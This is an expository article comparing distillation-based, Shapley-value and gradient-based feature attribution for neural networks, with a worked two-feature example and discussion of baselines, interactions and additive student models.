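# Comparing distillation-based, Shapley-value and gradient-based feature attribution for neural networks

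## The task, the three families of methods and a small worked function

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by dividing it among the model's inputs, called features. For example, a neural network that scores loan applications might take a few dozen numbers about an applicant, such as income and the age of the oldest account, and return one score. An attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed, positive if it raised the score and negative if it lowered it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat this as a narrower problem than explanation in general, which also covers explanation by example, rule and counterfactual.

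The reasons for wanting such numbers go back at least to the mid-1990s, when Craven and Shavlik pointed out in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* that designers and users need to understand how a system reaches its decisions before they can trust it, and that a network may have found a relationship in the data that no scientist had noticed. Readable models already existed, but networks predicted better on many problems, so people wanted to keep the network and understand it too.

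Lenders also have a regulatory reason, because credit-scoring rules require some features to move the score in one direction only. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, trained a network on data from the credit-scoring company FICO and found that 15 of the 16 features that should behave this way did. The exception, the number of months since the applicant last opened an account, should have lowered the output as it grew, but raised it. To confirm this on the network itself, they set the feature to a range of values for every applicant in the data, and the prediction rose with it for 70% of applicants. The same group also used attributions for debugging, following a network as it overfitted a medical dataset. They found that much of the problem was outputs becoming too extreme, although they had expected the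 network's response to each feature to become bumpier.

An attribution describes only the model. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, recall a model of medical records that linked asthma to a lower chance of dying of pneumonia. An attribution that gives asthma a negative share of the predicted risk is correct about that model but would be bad medical advice. Sarpong and Commey point out more generally that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some chosen reference data, and that these associations are causal effects only under assumptions that people rarely state and that hold even less often.

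Attributions can be local or global. A local attribution concerns one prediction, such as the score of one applicant. A global one concerns the model's general behaviour, such as how it uses income across all applicants. Tan and colleagues prefer to give the global answer as a curve, the *feature shape*, which plots a feature's contribution against every value the feature can take. One point on the curve is a local attribution, and averaging over the curve gives a single global number. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) considers two other global measures, how much of the output's variance a feature accounts for and how much the feature improves the model's performance. Local attributions are usually more accurate for an individual case, but reading thousands of them takes a long time, and it's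 unclear whether they can be combined without contradiction. The FICO check needed a global view, or at least many local ones, because no single prediction can show that a curve slopes the wrong way.

### Where the methods come from

Distillation-based methods train a simpler model, the *student*, to reproduce the outputs of the network, the *teacher*, and then interpret the student to explain the network. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, Trepan, could use the network to label any input, and grew a decision tree of at most 15 internal nodes to match it. On four datasets (heart disease, votes in Congress and two problems about DNA), the trees' *fidelity*, the proportion of test cases on which they gave the same answer as their networks, was 86% to 96%. The trees also predicted better than trees that two standard algorithms grew directly from the data.

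The same technique was later used for *model compression*, where the aim was a model that needed less computation, not one that people could interpret. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana run unlabelled data through the large model, record its scores, and train the small model on those scores instead of the original labels. A perfect student would reproduce even the teacher's mistakes, which is what someone explaining the teacher wants. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed the approach with a different compression technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, and the name *distillation* stuck. Tan and colleagues returned to using distillation for explanation, with students that are sums of one curve per feature. Unlike a decision tree, an additive student consists of a separate share for each feature, so the attribution needs no further step. LIME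 (2016) is a local variant that fits a linear student in the neighbourhood of a single input.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together and how they might share it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in a game. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it more concretely as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Shapley-value attribution treats the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated such values by sampling in 2014, and in 2017 Lundberg and Lee published SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which became the best-known version. The analogy with games is imperfect because a player can stay out of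 a coalition, but a network needs a value for every input. A Shapley attribution therefore also needs a stand-in for missing features.

Gradient methods use the gradient of a network's output at a given input, which measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. The backpropagation software that trains networks can compute it quickly. Saliency maps, which Simonyan and colleagues introduced around 2014, shade each pixel of an image by the size of its gradient. Because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the input, a feature that contributed a lot to the output can still have a gradient near zero if the output has since flattened out. Integrated gradients, introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues in 2017, addresses this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. Fumagalli and colleagues separate methods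 that take the gradient with respect to the features directly from those that pass attributions backwards through the network layer by layer, such as DeepLIFT. Both kinds require a differentiable model and access to its internals, whereas distillation and the general form of SHAP need only its outputs.

### Main effects, interactions and the functional ANOVA

These methods were built for different purposes, but their results have a common form. An *additive explanation* writes the model's output as a constant plus one term per feature:

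$$g(x) = h_0 + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + \dots + h_d(x_d).$$

For a single prediction, each term is a number, $\phi_i$. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) put a distilled student, Shapley values and a gradient method into this form to compare them in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, a later, retitled version of the distillation paper.

Many attribution methods also aim for *completeness*. The attributions should sum to the difference between the prediction and the output at a *baseline*, the reference input (or distribution of inputs) against which the method measures contributions:

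$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Here $x'$ is the baseline. If the baseline is a distribution instead of a single point, the average output over that distribution replaces $f(x')$. Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features.

Where the shares become hard to settle depends on what kind of function the network has learned. A *main effect* is the part of a function that depends on one feature alone. An *interaction* depends on several features jointly, and no sum of single-feature terms can reproduce it. The standard way to separate them is the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trace to work by Hoeffding in 1948. For two features it reads

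$$f(x_1, x_2) = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_{12}(x_1, x_2).$$

When the features are independent, averages are enough to find every piece. The constant $f_0$ is the average output. To get $f_1$, hold $x_1$ fixed, average the output over $x_2$, and subtract $f_0$. Do the same for $f_2$ with the roles exchanged. Whatever remains is the interaction. With more features the procedure continues upwards through pairs, triples and so on: for any set $S$ of features,

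$$f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right] - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} f_T(x_T),$$

where the sum runs over all the smaller sets inside $S$, including the empty one.

When the features are independent, every piece except the constant averages to zero over each of its own features, and the pieces are uncorrelated. Their variances therefore add to the variance of the whole function, and the decomposition is unique. This no longer holds when the features are dependent. The averages then don't isolate pure interactions, and statisticians have to impose a weaker condition, which requires each piece to be uncorrelated only with functions of some but not all of its own features.

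Without the zero-average condition, "main effect" and "interaction" have no fixed meaning, because effects can be moved between the main terms and the interaction term without changing any prediction. Lengerich and colleagues show this with logical AND and OR, which look like two different interactions between a pair of yes/no inputs. If all four input combinations are equally likely, removing the main effects from either function leaves an exclusive-or of size 0.25, with opposite signs for the two functions. Tan and colleagues report an example from real data, a model of hospital records in which the apparent relationship between blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measure, and the prediction changed significantly when the main effects were moved out of the interactions.

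### A function small enough to check by hand

Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_1 x_2^2,$$

with both inputs independent and uniform on $[-1, 1]$, and suppose that a network has learned it exactly. Real networks don't manage this even on simple formulas, and their errors then show up in the explanations. Assuming a perfect network means that anything odd in an attribution comes from the method. The prediction to explain is $f(1, 1) = 2$.

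The average of $f$ is 0 because its values at $x_1$ and $-x_1$ cancel. Averaging over $x_2$ with $x_1$ fixed gives $x_1 + x_1/3 = 4x_1/3$, since the average of $x_2^2$ on this interval is $1/3$. Averaging over $x_1$ with $x_2$ fixed gives 0 for every $x_2$. Subtracting these averages from $f$ leaves $x_1(x_2^2 - 1/3)$.

| Piece | Formula | Value at (1, 1) | Share of the variance of $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
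| Constant | $0$ | $0$ | none |
| Main effect of $x_1$ | $4x_1/3$ | $4/3$ | 95% |
| Main effect of $x_2$ | $0$ | $0$ | 0% |
| Interaction | $x_1(x_2^2 - 1/3)$ | $2/3$ | 5% |

The network uses $x_2$, but its effects cancel in the average, which is why its entry is zero. Moving $x_2$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 1 to 2 if $x_1 = 1$ and lowers it from −1 to −2 if $x_1 = -1$. The last column is also easy to misread, because the interaction accounts for about a twentieth of the variance over all inputs but a third of this prediction.

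We square $x_2$ so that the interaction also contributes to a main effect. The average of $x_2^2$ is 1/3, so the product adds $x_1/3$ to the main effect of $x_1$. One of the test functions in Tan and colleagues contains the simpler product $x_1 x_2$, which averages to zero over either feature and so adds nothing to the main effects. Their student's curve for $x_2$ was the same with or without that product. We also keep the features independent, so that the example has an interaction but no statistical dependence. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) attributes most disagreement between explanation methods to these two sources.

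Someone who had never heard of the functional ANOVA would probably split the function as written, into a main effect $x_1$ and an interaction $x_1 x_2^2$, and divide the prediction into 1 and 1. That is one member of a whole family. For any constant $c$,

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (1 + c)\,x_1 + x_1(x_2^2 - c).$$

Setting $c = 1/3$ gives the split in the table, $4/3$ and $2/3$. Setting $c = 1$ gives 2 and 0, so the interaction is zero at this input. The function's output is the same for every $c$. The functional ANOVA uses $c = 1/3$ because it is the only value for which the interaction averages to zero over $x_2$ under the uniform distribution. Inputs with a different spread would give a different $c$.

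Even with $c$ settled, no additive explanation can match $f$ everywhere. In an additive function, moving $x_2$ from 0 to 1 changes the output by the same amount whatever $x_1$ is. In $f$, the change is +1 for one value of $x_1$ and −1 for the other. Which additive approximation is best depends on how one measures the error and over which inputs.

For the single prediction the difficulty takes another form, since plenty of pairs of numbers add up to 2. The main effects alone give $4/3$ to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, which leaves $2/3$ unexplained. One could instead credit each feature with every interaction it takes part in, its *total effect* in the terms of Tan and colleagues. Then $x_1$ gets 2 and $x_2$ gets $2/3$, and the sum is $8/3$, because the interaction has entered the account twice. A complete attribution measured from the average output of 0 has to land between these. If $x_1$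 keeps its main effect and a fraction $t$ of the interaction goes to it as well, the shares are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}t, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{2}{3}(1 - t),$$

and they sum to 2 for every $t$. The interaction belongs to both features, and neither produces it without the other. An even split is an obvious candidate and one can defend it as fair, but the fairness principle is something the analyst brings. The formula for $f$ doesn't contain it. Tan and colleagues, after comparing several methods on a function with known interactions, concluded that all the allocations were valid and that they had no way to measure which was better.

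## Deciding what is explained and what counts as an absent feature

An attribution depends on how interactions are divided up, and also on three choices the analyst makes before computing anything. The analyst has to pick one output to explain, settle on a list of features, and decide what it means for a feature to be absent. Software usually has defaults for these choices, so people often make them without noticing. On the worked function, these choices alone can move all the credit from one feature to the other.

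### The output and the features

Many classifiers compute a score for each class, called a *logit*, and then convert the logits into probabilities. Sarpong and Commey define attributions on the logit, while Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, explain the probability. The conversion isn't linear, so the two attributions differ. Suppose the worked function, $f = x_1(1 + x_2^2)$, is the logit of a yes/no classifier, so that the probability of "yes" is $1/(1+e^{-f})$. With $x_1 = 1$, moving $x_2$ from 0 to 1 raises the logit from 1 to 2 and the probability from 0.73 to 0.88. But $f$ always has the same sign as $x_1$, so $x_2$ can never change the predicted class, and an explanation of the predicted class rather than the score should give $x_2$ an attribution of zero.

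Converting logits to probabilities can also create interactions between features. If two features each add 2 to a logit that starts at 0, the logit is a plain sum and each feature's share is 2. In probabilities, whichever feature comes first adds 0.38 and the other adds 0.10, so each feature's contribution depends on the order. This is a good reason to explain logits, but they have a drawback with more than two classes. Adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a feature can get a large share of the "cat" logit without making "cat" any more likely. An analyst can avoid this by explaining the difference between two logits. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that the Shapley axioms require a separate attribution for each output rather than one for all the classes at once.

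When several columns of a dataset measure nearly the same thing, it is not obvious whether to count them as separate features. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, propose combining the Shapley values of dependent features so that the group gets a single value. This loses the separate values for each feature, though they may not have been very informative.

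### Three ways to leave a feature out

A *value function* $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Write $x_S$ for the actual values of those features and $\bar{S}$ for the absent ones. Most attribution work uses one of three definitions:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}}), \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\right], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

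Suppose a loan applicant has a high income, and income is the only feature present. The single-baseline version fills in the other features from one fixed reference applicant. The *marginal* version fills them in from every applicant in the data and averages the results. The *conditional* version averages only over applicants with the same high income. Marginal values are also called *interventional*, and conditional values are also called *observational*. The two are equal when the features are independent, because the other features then have the same distribution at every income.

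A single baseline requires only one run of the model for each set of features, and it makes explicit what the input is being compared with. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that the baseline can be chosen to suit the person asking. A rejected applicant can't become younger, so a baseline of the same age keeps age out of the explanation. Often, though, there is no compelling choice. Sarpong and Commey list all zeros, the average input, a random training example and, for images, a blurred copy as possible baselines. An all-black baseline gives no credit to any pixel that is black in the image, even if the black pixels are what make the image recognisable.

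With marginal Shapley values, the analyst uses many baselines instead of searching for one good one, and needs only a sample of data. Merrick and Taly (2019) show in *The Explanation Game* that these values are averages of single-baseline Shapley values, with the baselines drawn from the data. An attribution is therefore a contrast with a population that the analyst can choose. For example, a rejected applicant would probably find a comparison with approved applicants more useful than one with everybody.

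Conditional values are attractive because they involve only realistic inputs, but they are much harder to compute. The analyst has to estimate how the absent features behave given every possible set of present ones. With continuous features, usually no other record matches the input exactly, and Sundararajan and Najmi note that using the raw data then gives every feature an equal share. After they added a tiny amount of noise to a dataset of diabetes patients, body mass index and sex received identical attributions. Treating nearby records as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close a record must be to count as a match.

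### What the baseline does to the worked function

The prediction to explain is again $f(1, 1) = 2$. The table gives the output for each set of present features. Marginal and conditional values share a column because the two inputs are independent.

| Features present | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 0) | Marginal or conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
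| $x_2$ only | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

From a baseline of (0, 0), both features change, and the method must divide an output change of 2 between them. From (1, 0), only $x_2$ changes, and the output rises from 1 to 2. Any complete method that gives nothing to an unchanged feature must therefore return $(0, 1)$, however it handles interactions. From (0, 1), only $x_1$ changes, so the result is $(2, 0)$. These attributions can all be correct because each explains the same prediction relative to a different baseline.

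Baselines that sound similar can also give different results. The average input here is (0, 0), where the output equals the average output, so the total to share is 2 with either baseline. But $x_1$ alone accounts for 1 if we set $x_2$ to its average, and for 4/3, its main effect, if we average the output over all values of $x_2$.

Shapley values and integrated gradients both require the analyst to specify a baseline or a distribution of baselines. The plain gradient has no baseline because it does not compare the input with a reference input. Multiplying the gradient by the input, as Tan and colleagues do in their gradient-based explanation, introduces a baseline of zero, since a feature's value is its distance from zero. A distilled student has no baseline setting, but its curves minimise the average error over its training inputs, so choosing those inputs serves the same purpose as choosing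 a baseline.

### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but computed marginal ones as an approximation, assuming for simplicity that features are independent. Aas and colleagues warned that this could give very wrong explanations, even of a linear model, and developed better estimates of the conditional values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that marginal expectations were the right definition and that it was a mistake to replace them with better estimates of the conditional ones.

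Their example is the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, with two binary features that are always equal and take the values 0 and 1 equally often. At (1, 1) the output is 1/2 above its average. Marginal Shapley values give all of that to $x_1$. Conditional Shapley values give 1/4 to each feature, even though the model doesn't use $x_2$. This is because $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so knowing $x_2$ alone raises the expected output to 1.

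The argument behind the example is causal. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world, and one can change an input while holding the others fixed. To learn the effect of setting $x_2$, one must keep $x_1$ from changing with it, but conditioning on $x_2$ lets $x_1$ change.

The problem also occurs with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, and conditional values still gave credit to the other seven. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to four features from a US health survey. When they added body mass index to the features being explained, conditional values gave it some of the credit and the other features less, though it was not an input to the model.

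Frye and colleagues argue for conditional values because marginal values require running the model on spliced inputs, such as a handwritten digit with some of its pixels taken from other digits. Training doesn't constrain the network's output on such inputs, so the attribution averages over outputs that may be meaningless. They tested this on generated data with 20 features that normally agree, apart from noise, and outliers in which the first five disagree with the rest. An outlier detector classified all the data correctly, so those five features should have received the five largest attributions. But splicing itself produced inputs that looked like outliers, and marginal Shapley values failed to rank the five features highest for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional values made far fewer errors.

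Frye and colleagues also trained a network on census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data, yet the marginal Shapley value for sex over the whole dataset fell to zero, while the conditional value hardly changed. In their view, the marginal result conceals a bias.

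Someone on Janzing's side could answer that zero is correct, because the new network gets almost the same predictions from features correlated with sex. Much of this disagreement is about what "depends on sex" means. A developer who has removed a sensitive feature and wants to confirm that the model no longer uses it needs marginal values. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional values could suggest the removal had failed. An auditor looking for proxies can learn something from conditional values, although Chen and colleagues note that checking correlations would also find the proxies.

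Marginal attributions are more vulnerable to deliberate deception. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes work by Slack and colleagues on models that rely entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic inputs but behave differently on unrealistic ones. Marginal attributions can then give the sensitive feature no credit, even though the model uses it in every case that matters.

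Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they test one example of each purpose. In the example about being true to the model, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to their averages in that order. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted log odds of default much faster. This was nearly guaranteed, because a feature's marginal Shapley value in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much setting the feature to its average lowers the log odds.

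The test of being true to the data is more informative. It used real measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients and a simulated outcome that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a group of similar ones and drop the rest. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they spread credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. But an elastic net, which keeps groups of similar genes together, did about as well with marginal values and took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours. So even for scientific discovery, it may be better to change the model than the value function. Neither option establishes causal relationships among the genes.

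Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise, ManifoldShap. It sets the present features by intervention, as the marginal version does, but averages only over completed inputs that fall in a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of realistic ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}\right].$$

In practice a second model has to learn which inputs are realistic. This prevents the deception described by Slack and colleagues, and the attributions are less sensitive to correlations than conditional ones, though correlations can still affect them. In Janzing's example the only realistic inputs have $x_1 = x_2$. If $\mathcal{Z}$ contains just those, setting $x_2 = 1$ forces $x_1 = 1$, and the unused feature again gets an attribution of 1/4. According to Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, an explanation must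 depend either on how the model extrapolates beyond the data or on the correlations within the data.

In practice, the marginal approach is more common. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, use marginal values by default. Marginal values seem right for explaining a particular network, provided that someone checks how the network behaves on the spliced inputs.

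### Many unique answers

The Shapley value is the only division of a payoff that satisfies four axioms: completeness, symmetry, linearity, and a zero share for any player who never adds anything. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this uniqueness is a weak reason to prefer SHAP, though people often cite it, because the theorem is about the value function $v$, and a model $f$ doesn't come with one. Each way of building $v$ from $f$ has its own unique Shapley values. The axioms can also hold for $v$ but fail for $f$, as in Janzing's example, where $x_2$ never affects $f$ but does affect $v_{\text{cond}}$.

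Merrick and Taly illustrate the range with two invented models that recommend applicants to a moving company. One recommends every man, and the other recommends only men who are good at lifting. In their example, 90% of applicants are men, and half of all applicants are good lifters, all of them men. The table shows the exact Shapley values for a man who is a good lifter, first for being male and then for lifting.

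| How absent features get their values | Model recommends all men | Model recommends men who lift well |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |
| Marginal | 0.10, 0 | 0.050, 0.450 |
| Each absent feature drawn separately | 0.10, 0 | 0.075, 0.475 |
| All combinations equally likely | 0.50, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |

Published methods have used all four rows. The model in the last column treats its two features identically, but only the bottom row gives them equal shares. Merrick and Taly consider the unequal shares an artefact of the data. Janzing and colleagues, discussing a similar example, find them reasonable because the attribution explains a departure from the average, and a feature whose value is further from its own average contributes more to that departure. Nearly every applicant is male, so being male does little to distinguish this applicant from the average.

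Sundararajan and Najmi prove a uniqueness theorem that applies to the model itself. Given a baseline, single-baseline Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy a longer list of axioms. One of these is *demand monotonicity*, which requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature can't reduce its share. They also prove that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a list with *proportionality* in place of that axiom. Proportionality requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the shares are proportional to the feature values. The two lists therefore lead to different methods even when the baseline is fixed, and neither theorem determines which baseline to use.

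### Correlated features in a distilled student

A student can train on real inputs alone, without spliced ones, but correlated features can still leave unclear which features the teacher uses. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the training inputs and the teacher computes $x_1$, then a student that uses $x_1$, one that uses $x_2$ and one that uses half of each all fit perfectly, and those inputs can't be used to tell them apart.

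Tan and colleagues tested a nearly as extreme case on Bikeshare, a dataset for predicting bicycle rentals from the weather and the calendar. Two of its features, temperature and "feeling temperature", have a correlation of 0.988. The researchers doubled the number of rentals wherever the temperature was between 15 and 18, without changing any features, then retrained the network and fitted an additive student to it. The student's temperature curve gained a bump, as it should have, but so did its curve for feeling temperature, which the rule for changing the labels did not use. For comparison, they also raised the labels within a band of humidity, whose highest correlation with any other feature is 0.346.

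The second bump may come from the network rather than the student. Like the student, the network had to learn the change from data in which the two temperatures almost always moved together, and it could easily have used both. In that case the second bump describes the network correctly. Varying one temperature while holding the other fixed would help show whether it did use both, but that would mean running the network on weather that hardly ever occurs. When reading these curves, it is safer to treat the two temperatures as one feature.

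### Attribution without spliced inputs

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, avoid baselines altogether. They define feature attribution so that an explanation must come from the unmodified dataset, which rules out LIME and the usual implementations of SHAP. Their own method, DFAX, starts from the classifier's stored predictions for that dataset. For each feature $s$ it computes

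$$I_s = p_s(x_s \mid \text{same predicted class}) - p_s(x_s \mid \text{other classes}),$$

where $p_s$ is the estimated density of that one feature. A feature scores highly if its value is common among inputs that the classifier puts in the same class and rare among the others. There is nothing to mask, and the classifier doesn't have to run again.

Li and Ting compared two versions of DFAX with five existing methods on ten datasets of tables, text and images. They replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and recorded how the predicted probability fell. They also ran the test in reverse, restoring features one by one. DFAX took the top places on nine datasets and roughly tied on the tenth. SHAP did worse on average than a random ranking when features were restored. The test is an odd one for this purpose because the definition doesn't allow noise-filled inputs in an explanation.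 Li and Ting reply that the rule applies to building an explanation, not to evaluating it.

DFAX also has the main problem of conditional values, because it can't distinguish a feature the classifier uses from another feature that is merely correlated with it. In Janzing's example, both features would get the same score. Since DFAX examines features one at a time, it can also miss interactions completely. If a classifier outputs "yes" whenever $x_1 x_2$ is positive, with both inputs uniform on $[-1, 1]$, each feature has the same distribution in both classes and scores zero, though the prediction depends on both. DFAX's scores also don't sum to the output, so it avoids choosing a baseline partly by giving up completeness.

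## Training an additive student and checking that it speaks for the network

Like DFAX, additive distillation can work entirely from a network's outputs on ordinary data, but it differs in fitting a model to those outputs. The model's curves add up to a prediction, which we can compare with the network's. Tan and colleagues developed the method for fully connected networks that take tabular data as input.

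### Fitting the curves

The first step is to run the network on a set of inputs, either its own training data without the labels or new unlabelled data, and record its output $F(x)$ for each one. This output is the predicted score if the network predicts a quantity and the logit if it is a classifier. Logits suit an additive student better than probabilities do, because converting them to probabilities can create interactions that no sum of curves can reproduce.

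Next, find the constant and the curves that minimise the mean squared difference between student and network over the $T$ inputs:

$$L(h_0, \dots, h_d) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(F(x^t) - h_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i(x_i^t)\Big)^2.$$

Tan and colleagues tried two kinds of curve. Their first student, SAT (student bagged additive boosted trees), builds each feature's curve from many small decision trees that split only on that feature. Training cycles through the features for many rounds. At each step, it fits a small tree on one feature to the part of the network's output that the student doesn't yet reproduce, then adds the tree to that feature's curve. Trees are sensitive to the sample they train on, so SAT averages over many of them. The second student, SAS (student additive splines), uses smooth curves made of cubic pieces, with a penalty on wiggliness set by cross-validation.

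Trees follow sudden jumps better, but they can be jagged where there is little data. Overall the choice hardly mattered. On a dataset of loan scores, the root-mean-square difference from the network was 1.74 for SAT and 1.71 for SAS. On the FICO data, it was 0.15 logits for SAT and 0.14 for SAS. The errors below are also root mean squares unless stated otherwise.

To read the result, one shifts each curve to average zero over the data, which makes $h_0$ the average output. A feature's local attribution is then the height of its curve at the feature's value. For a single global number, one can average the absolute heights over the data, since the signed heights average to zero.

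These attributions satisfy completeness for the student, but only approximately for the network. They sum to the student's output minus the average, and the student's output may differ noticeably from the network's on any particular input. That difference is easy to report next to the attributions.

### Pairwise terms and other students

When a sum of curves isn't close enough to the network, one can add terms $h_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ for pairs of features. In the Bikeshare data, Tan and colleagues found a strong interaction between the hour and whether it is a working day. Demand peaks at 7–9am and 5–7pm on working days, and between 10am and 4pm on other days. A single curve for the hour averages the two patterns. The network's error in predicting rentals was 0.38. The additive student's error was 0.98, and adding pairwise terms reduced it to 0.60. Much of the remaining gap may come from interactions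 among three or more features, since the network had also learned one among hour, working day and temperature.

In the later version of the paper, Tan and colleagues report that pairwise terms also helped on the loan data, where the error fell from 2.35 to 2.13, but made almost no difference on three classification datasets. Pairwise terms make the explanation harder to read. The 24 features of the FICO data form 276 pairs, and each pairwise term belongs to two features, so the student no longer gives each feature one number. The pairwise terms can also absorb main effects unless a constraint, such as the zero-average condition of the functional ANOVA, fixes the split.

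A decision tree can represent interactions without special terms. A large tree did as well as the student with pairwise terms on Bikeshare, but it did worse than even a linear student on the pneumonia and FICO data, probably because it overfitted. To match the plain additive student on Bikeshare, a tree needed six levels and 64 leaves, too many to read on a printed page.

A sparse linear student is much easier to read because it has only one coefficient for each feature it keeps. But it represents each feature's effect as a straight line, and demand for bicycles doesn't rise steadily through the day. The linear student's error on Bikeshare was 1.39.

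Neural additive models, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2020, learn each curve with its own small neural network. They are still sums of single-feature curves, so they miss interactions just as SAT and SAS do. Some methods, such as LIME, fit a student around only one input.

### The best additive student for the worked function

For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_1 x_2^2$, with independent inputs uniform on $[-1, 1]$, the functional ANOVA gives the best additive student without any training. Write $f = M + I$, where $M = 4x_1/3$ is the main-effect part and $I = x_1(x_2^2 - 1/3)$ is the interaction. For any additive student $g$, the difference $M - g$ is a sum of single-feature functions, and $I$ is uncorrelated with all of those. The squared error therefore splits in two:

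$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f - g)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(M - g)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[I^2\right].$$

The student can't change the second part, so its best fit is $g = M$. Its curve for $x_1$ is a straight line with slope $4/3$, and its curve for $x_2$ is flat at zero. At $(1, 1)$ the network outputs 2 and the attributions are $(4/3, 0)$, which leaves $2/3$ unexplained.

The student has an $R^2$ of 95%, which is excellent by the usual standard, meaning that it reproduces 95% of the variance in the network's output. But a reader would conclude from the flat curve that $x_2$ has no effect on the network's output, when moving $x_2$ from 0 to 1 doubles the output at $x_1 = 1$. The student's typical error is 0.17, and $(1, 1)$ is one of the four points where its error is largest.

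Suppose now that the training inputs come from $[0, 1]$ instead, with the same network. The average output becomes $2/3$, and the best curves are

$$h_1(x_1) = \tfrac{4}{3}x_1 - \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad h_2(x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

| Training inputs | Average output | Share of $x_1$ at (1, 1) | Share of $x_2$ at (1, 1) | Unexplained | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[-1, 1]$ | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 95% |
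| $[0, 1]$ | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 96% |

When $x_1$ is never negative, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 never lowers the output, so the effects of $x_2$ no longer cancel and its attribution is a third of a unit. The fidelity is almost the same in both rows, so it doesn't show that the explanation has changed. The training inputs act as the baseline, so an analyst who publishes the curves should also describe those inputs.

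### Whether the student describes the network or the data

A student's curves might merely show patterns in the data that any good model would find. To test this, Tan and colleagues generated 50,000 samples from a known function, $F_1$. It is a sum of single-feature terms, such as $3x_1$, $x_2^3$ and $2\cos(\pi x_8)$, and depends on eight features. Two further features had no effect. They trained a large network, with two hidden layers of 512 units, and a small one, with one hidden layer of eight units. They then fitted a SAT student to each network and trained the same kind of additive model directly on the data.

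| Model | Its error in predicting $F_1$ | Its student's error in predicting $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Large network | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Small network | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Additive model trained on the data | 0.02 | – |

The last row, the control, shows that additive trees can reproduce the true curves almost perfectly, so if the students had been describing the data, both would have had errors near 0.02. Instead, each student's error was about the same as its own network's. The large network's student followed the true curves except in some complicated stretches, while the small network's student captured only their general shape.

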